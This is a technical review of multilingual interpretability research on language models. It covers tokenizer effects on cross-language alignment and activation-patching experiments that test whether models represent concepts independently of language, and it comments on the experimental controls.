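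The researchers ignored differences in capitals, spacing and character encoding, and limited each stretch to 16 tokens. Of 11,504 passages, 11,495 aligned from beginning to end. This check doesn't work for translations, because comparing characters can't show that "know" and "conozco" correspond. It might work between Serbian's two scripts if the researcher first converts one into the other.

### Better vocabulary and cross-language similarity

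The tokenizer also affects what a model learns, so it can change how similarly the model represents two languages. To measure this, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each in *Alignment without Transfer* (2026). Some models learned one language, while others learned English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The tokenizers all had about 64,000 tokens but were built from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages can give each language more of its vocabulary and split that language's words into fewer pieces.

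They measured alignment as the share of sentences whose true translation was the closest match in both directions. They also measured transfer, which here means how much adding a second language to the training data improves predictions in the first. It is unrelated to circuit transfer:

transfer = (loss of one-language model − loss of two-language model) / loss of one-language model

Loss measures prediction error, so a negative value means that the second language made predictions worse. The models in each comparison had seen the same number of tokens in the language under test. The transfer columns below are averages over the four language pairs:

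| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer with English–German alignment of at least 0.90 | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Better vocabulary allocation raised alignment mostly in layers 0 to 8. In later layers, alignment was already high with every tokenizer. But differences in transfer between tokenizers were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.42 from English and 0.07 into English), so more similar representations did not noticeably help the models learn one language from another.

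Better allocation also improves a model's text prediction, which could have raised alignment indirectly. When von Rad and colleagues compared models of similar quality, about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained. They trained only one model for each combination of languages and tokenizer, all the same size, so the result may not hold for larger models.

The tokenizer also affected how much the languages shared MLP neurons. The researchers ablated the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other. They subtracted the damage caused by ablating neurons for a different fact, then divided by the damage caused by ablating the second language's own top 100. With the two-language tokenizers, this ratio was 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic, compared with 0.34 and 0.10 with the 419-language tokenizer. It hardly changed for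 Chinese. So if a study finds that English shares more neurons with French than with Arabic, part of the difference may come from how much of the tokenizer's vocabulary each language received.

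## Swapping activations between languages

Word translation suits interchange interventions because one answer shows both which concept the model expressed and which language it used. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether Llama 2 7B represents concepts separately from the language they are expressed in.

### One word's activations in another word's translation

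Each of their prompts gives five example translations, then a word to translate. For instance, the source prompt translates "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely answer depended on the layer:

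| Patched layer | Answer in this example | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon") | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone (Italian for "lemon") | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 17–31 | libro (Italian for "book") | Source prompt | Source prompt |

A patch in layers 12 to 16 changes the language but not the concept. At that depth, the last token's state already contains the output language, but attention heads have not yet brought in the word's meaning. This middle stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, so the two steps may overlap more in those models. The order also depends on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

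*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) isolates the output language more narrowly, by swapping a 92-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream between prompts that called for different output languages. The model followed the inserted language rule about two thirds of the time. Replacing all the other dimensions instead never had this effect.

Patching the prompt's last token never made the Chinese word for "book" the most likely answer, because by the time that token's state contains the concept, it also contains the language. Dumas and colleagues instead patched the last token of the word being translated, at a chosen layer and every later one. This made the Chinese word for "book" the most likely answer, as long as the patch started no later than layer 15. After that layer, information about "lemon" had already reached the end of the prompt.

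The model can therefore use a state from a German word in a French-to-Chinese prompt. This doesn't settle whether the state is language-neutral, because the model would output the Chinese word for "book" in either case. It could have one code for "book" in every language and need only one way of expressing it in Chinese, or it could have a code bound to German and need a separate mechanism for translating German into Chinese.

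### Averaging a concept over languages

The next experiment separates the two hypotheses by averaging the states for "book" from five source prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose each state is the sum of a concept part c, which is the same in every language, and a language part l. The average is then

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

and the concept part keeps its full strength. If each language has its own code for "book", the average is a mixture of five codes, each at a fifth of its strength. The German-to-Chinese mechanism would receive a weak version of its usual input, mixed with four codes meant for other mechanisms. Language-bound concepts therefore predict that averaging will make the Chinese word less likely, and language-neutral concepts predict that it will do no harm.

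Averaging made the Chinese word more likely. The same happened in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over five sets of examples in a single language pair did not make the word more likely, so the gain came from combining languages. The model could also write definitions from the averaged state, and these were about as good as or better than those from an ordinary prompt.

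Chinese was both an input language for the average and the output language of the target prompt, which weakens the test because one of the five source prompts contained the word the model had to produce. Körner and colleagues avoided this overlap when they repeated the test on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. For French-to-English translation, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. For most target pairs, the model produced the right word at least as often with patching as when it translated the same concept normally, even early in training.

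The gains don't necessarily mean better translation. French "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado", and Körner and colleagues found that patching shifted the model's answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". Averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists only in French. Patching also stopped the model from copying French "tour" into English instead of translating it as "tower". The lack of a drop is therefore more informative than the size of the gains.

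Even if there is no drop, each language may still have its own code. Suppose each of the five languages has its own direction for "book", and the parts of the model that produce Chinese respond to each direction in proportion to its strength. The average contains every direction at a strength of 0.2, so the total response is 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as for one language at full strength. Researchers could check for this by taking the states for "book" in German and Russian, subtracting each language's average state over many words, and comparing the remainders. If the codes are separate, the remainders will be nearly unrelated, even though both lead to the same Chinese word.

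This uncertainty matters more now that researchers routinely use the swap as a measurement. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses the fraction of exactly correct words after patching to measure how strongly differently trained models share concepts between languages.

### A number signal in English and Spanish

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used activation patching to find Gemma 2B's circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. In both languages, head 13.7 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last token, and later MLP layers use it to choose the verb form. Head 17.4 also helps produce the correct form in both languages, while head 17.7 favours the wrong one.

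They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the output of head 13.7. A single direction separated singular from plural subjects. One neuron in layer 13's MLP responds to this signal, promoting plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and singular forms such as "is" and "has" when it is negative.

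To test whether the signal works across languages, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction v using only English sentences, then added it to or subtracted it from the head's output on Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± α · v

Adding the English direction changed the preferred Spanish verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. A general bias towards one form can't explain both changes. The top non-verb predictions stayed mostly the same, so the intervention didn't simply disrupt the model.

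However, the researchers choose the strength α, so the added signal may be stronger than any the head normally writes. Patching only the direction v from an English plural sentence into a Spanish singular one would keep the signal at a natural strength. The effect was also less complete in Gemma 2 2B, where head 19.3 plays the same role. In that model, the English direction reversed the preference on plural Spanish sentences but only weakened it on singular ones.

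The two circuits also differed near the output, where the layer 17 MLP in Gemma 2B contributed much more in Spanish than in English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found neurons in that layer that are specific to languages other than English. The languages may therefore share the number signal but use partly different neurons to turn it into a verb. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that late MLP layers mattered for the English past tense but not for Chinese. English and Spanish are fairly similar, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't test more distant languages or models outside the Gemma family.

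### English activations in prompts the model gets wrong

Swaps can also test why a model does worse in some languages. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They copied the English residual stream into the other language's run at one of the last two tokens, one layer at a time, and counted how many answers became correct.

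Such a patch could succeed just by carrying the letter of the right answer. As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues used English activations from an unrelated question with the same correct letter. On 148 reading questions in Italian, patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. For 41.2% of the questions, only the patch from the matching English question corrected the answer. In the other 27.7% that were corrected, the patch from the unrelated question also worked, so those corrections aren't evidence that the patch carried anything about the question's meaning.

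The matching patch corrected nearly all the answers when applied at the last token in the final layer, where any patch copies the source run's output.

The layer 14 result is good evidence that an Italian run can use question-specific content from an English one. Ravisankar and colleagues go further and conclude that the errors arise mainly because the model's middle-layer states for other languages are poorly aligned with its English states. But by layer 14 the English states may already encode which option is right, though not yet its letter. The patch would then supply the solution, and it would work even if the Italian run had processed the passage correctly and gone wrong in a later step.

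One test would be to patch in activations from an Italian rewording that the model answers correctly. If these corrected as many answers as English activations do, the benefit would come from any successful run rather than from English in particular. The paper's correlational evidence is also modest. Alignment with English was higher for correctly answered questions in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was significant in only eight.

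Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used unrelated items as a control in translation, where there is no answer letter to copy. They selected texts that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one language direction but badly in another, then patched the last token's activations from a good run into a bad run of either the same text or a different one.

When the good run was a translation into English, patches at layers 15 and 16 switched the bad run's output to English, and patches from a different text worked just as well as patches from the same text. Patches from the same text worked better only from layer 17 onward. When both runs had the same output language, patching from the same text at layer 17 raised a 100-point translation score by 1.79 on average, while patching from a different text lowered it by 2.35. Without the different-text control, patching only layer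 16 could have made a general signal to write English look like a transfer of meaning.

### Two scripts for the same words

*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) swaps activations to compare words in their native script with the same words in Latin letters. In one experiment on Gemma 2 9B, the source prompt translated a Hindi word, written in either script, into Italian. The target prompt translated a different word from Malayalam into Italian. The researchers patched the source activations at the word's last token into the target prompt, from a chosen layer onwards, and measured the probability of the source word's Italian translation.

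The probabilities followed almost the same curve across layers for both scripts, with a KL divergence below 0.01. Averaging the states over several Indian languages gave the same result. Saji and colleagues conclude that the model encodes concepts similarly in both scripts.

Their design is less strict than that of Dumas and colleagues because every prompt translates into Italian, so the predicted answer is also the source prompt's own answer. Five examples with Italian translations come before the Hindi word, so the patched state could already contain the Italian word. A source prompt that translates into another language, such as French, would address this problem. Equal success also doesn't mean that the states are the same, since two different codes can work equally well. Comparing the activations directly would address this second problem.

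Script made more difference on the output side. Saji and colleagues used the logit lens to follow translations from French into Malayalam and Tamil. The right word became visible one or two layers earlier when the model had to write it in Latin letters than in the native script. Even when the model was writing in a native script, pieces of the word in Latin letters sometimes appeared in the last ten layers, before the native characters did. This happened in six of the seven languages they measured, all but Chinese. In most languages it occurred in no more than about 1% of cases for the first piece of a word, but the rate was as high as 20% for the last piece.

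One proposal is that Latin letters are an intermediate step between concepts and the native script. The logit lens shows only which tokens an intermediate state resembles, so the Latin forms could be a by-product that doesn't contribute to the answer. Researchers could test the proposal by removing the directions for those tokens and checking whether the native-script answer gets worse.

### Swaps between separately trained models

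Zhou and colleagues swapped activations between small models that had each learned a single language. Their English and German models share no weights, and the 768 numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in the other's. Before patching, the researchers therefore fitted a map W at each layer, using the vectors X and Y that the two models produce for translated sentences:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

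The condition restricts W to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so it preserves all the distances and angles between the English sentence vectors. On new sentences, the German vector closest to a rotated English one should be the translation. Averaged over 36 language pairs, the closest vector was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

They then used the same rotations, without refitting them, on prompts about capital cities. They took the English model's state at the name of one country, rotated it, and inserted it at the name of another country in a prompt for the German model. The patch counted as a success if the first country's capital became more likely. They repeated this with models for French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese:

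| Inserted activation | Success rate in the five languages |
|---|---|
| The receiving model's own state for the other country | 76–98% |
| Rotated English state | 66–85% |
| Random vector with the statistics of English activations | About 50% |
| English state without rotation | Below 50% |

The rotated states may have succeeded so often because the two models organise meaning similarly, or just because the map is flexible. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers. If Zhou and colleagues had fitted it to the 30 countries in the test, success would be weak evidence of similar organisation. A rotation could match 30 English vectors to 30 German ones in any order, even pairing France with Japan, if the vectors in each language were roughly perpendicular and similar in length.

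However, they fitted the rotation to about 4,000 ordinary sentence pairs, using averages over whole sentences, and then applied it to single words in a different task. For this to work, the relations between meanings have to be similar in the two models. The results with an affine map, which can stretch and shift the vectors as well as rotate them, are also evidence against flexibility as the explanation. This more flexible map came closer to the German vectors but found the right translation less often. In the patching test, it raised the probability of both capitals, often with a larger increase for the original country's capital.

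That failure also shows a weakness in the success rate. A capital whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a success even if the model still gives its original answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the patches as flipping the prediction in most cases, but the success rate can't show that. They rejected the affine map using a stricter measure, which requires the new capital to gain more than the original one. That would be a better main measure for the rotation too. They also chose the best-performing starting layer for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German success rate was 79.7% instead of 85%.

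The results with random vectors show that an arbitrary disturbance is not enough, but random vectors succeed much more often on some tasks than on others. When the German model had to name a country's continent, random vectors succeeded 5.3% of the time and rotated English states 53.3%. When it had to name the composer of a musical work, the rates were 64.3% and 78.6%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

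None of the controls tests whether the rotation has to be fitted to correctly matched translations. Researchers could test this by fitting another rotation to shuffled sentence pairs, which would be just as flexible but would not match sentences by meaning. Zhou and colleagues shuffled sentences this way when measuring the models' similarity, but not when patching. If the shuffled rotation succeeded only about half the time on capitals, the case for shared structure would be much stronger.

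### What happens before the patch

The English and German models have no heads or neurons in common, yet a rotated state from one often works in the other. A successful swap therefore shows that the receiving run can use the inserted state's content at that site, but not that the two runs computed this content in the same way, because the patch overwrites whatever the receiving run had computed there. Similarly, Qian and Scherrer note that their patches identify the information available in a state but not necessarily where the model computed it.

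For example, a model might determine a subject's number from the noun in English and from the article "los" in Spanish. Changing the article and the noun separately would reveal this difference, but swapping the resulting number signal could not.

Besides swapping activations, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the same head carries the number signal to the last token in both languages. This doesn't explain how the model determines the number. To find out, researchers would have to trace which earlier components produce the signal in each language, ablate them, and check whether the signal disappears in both.
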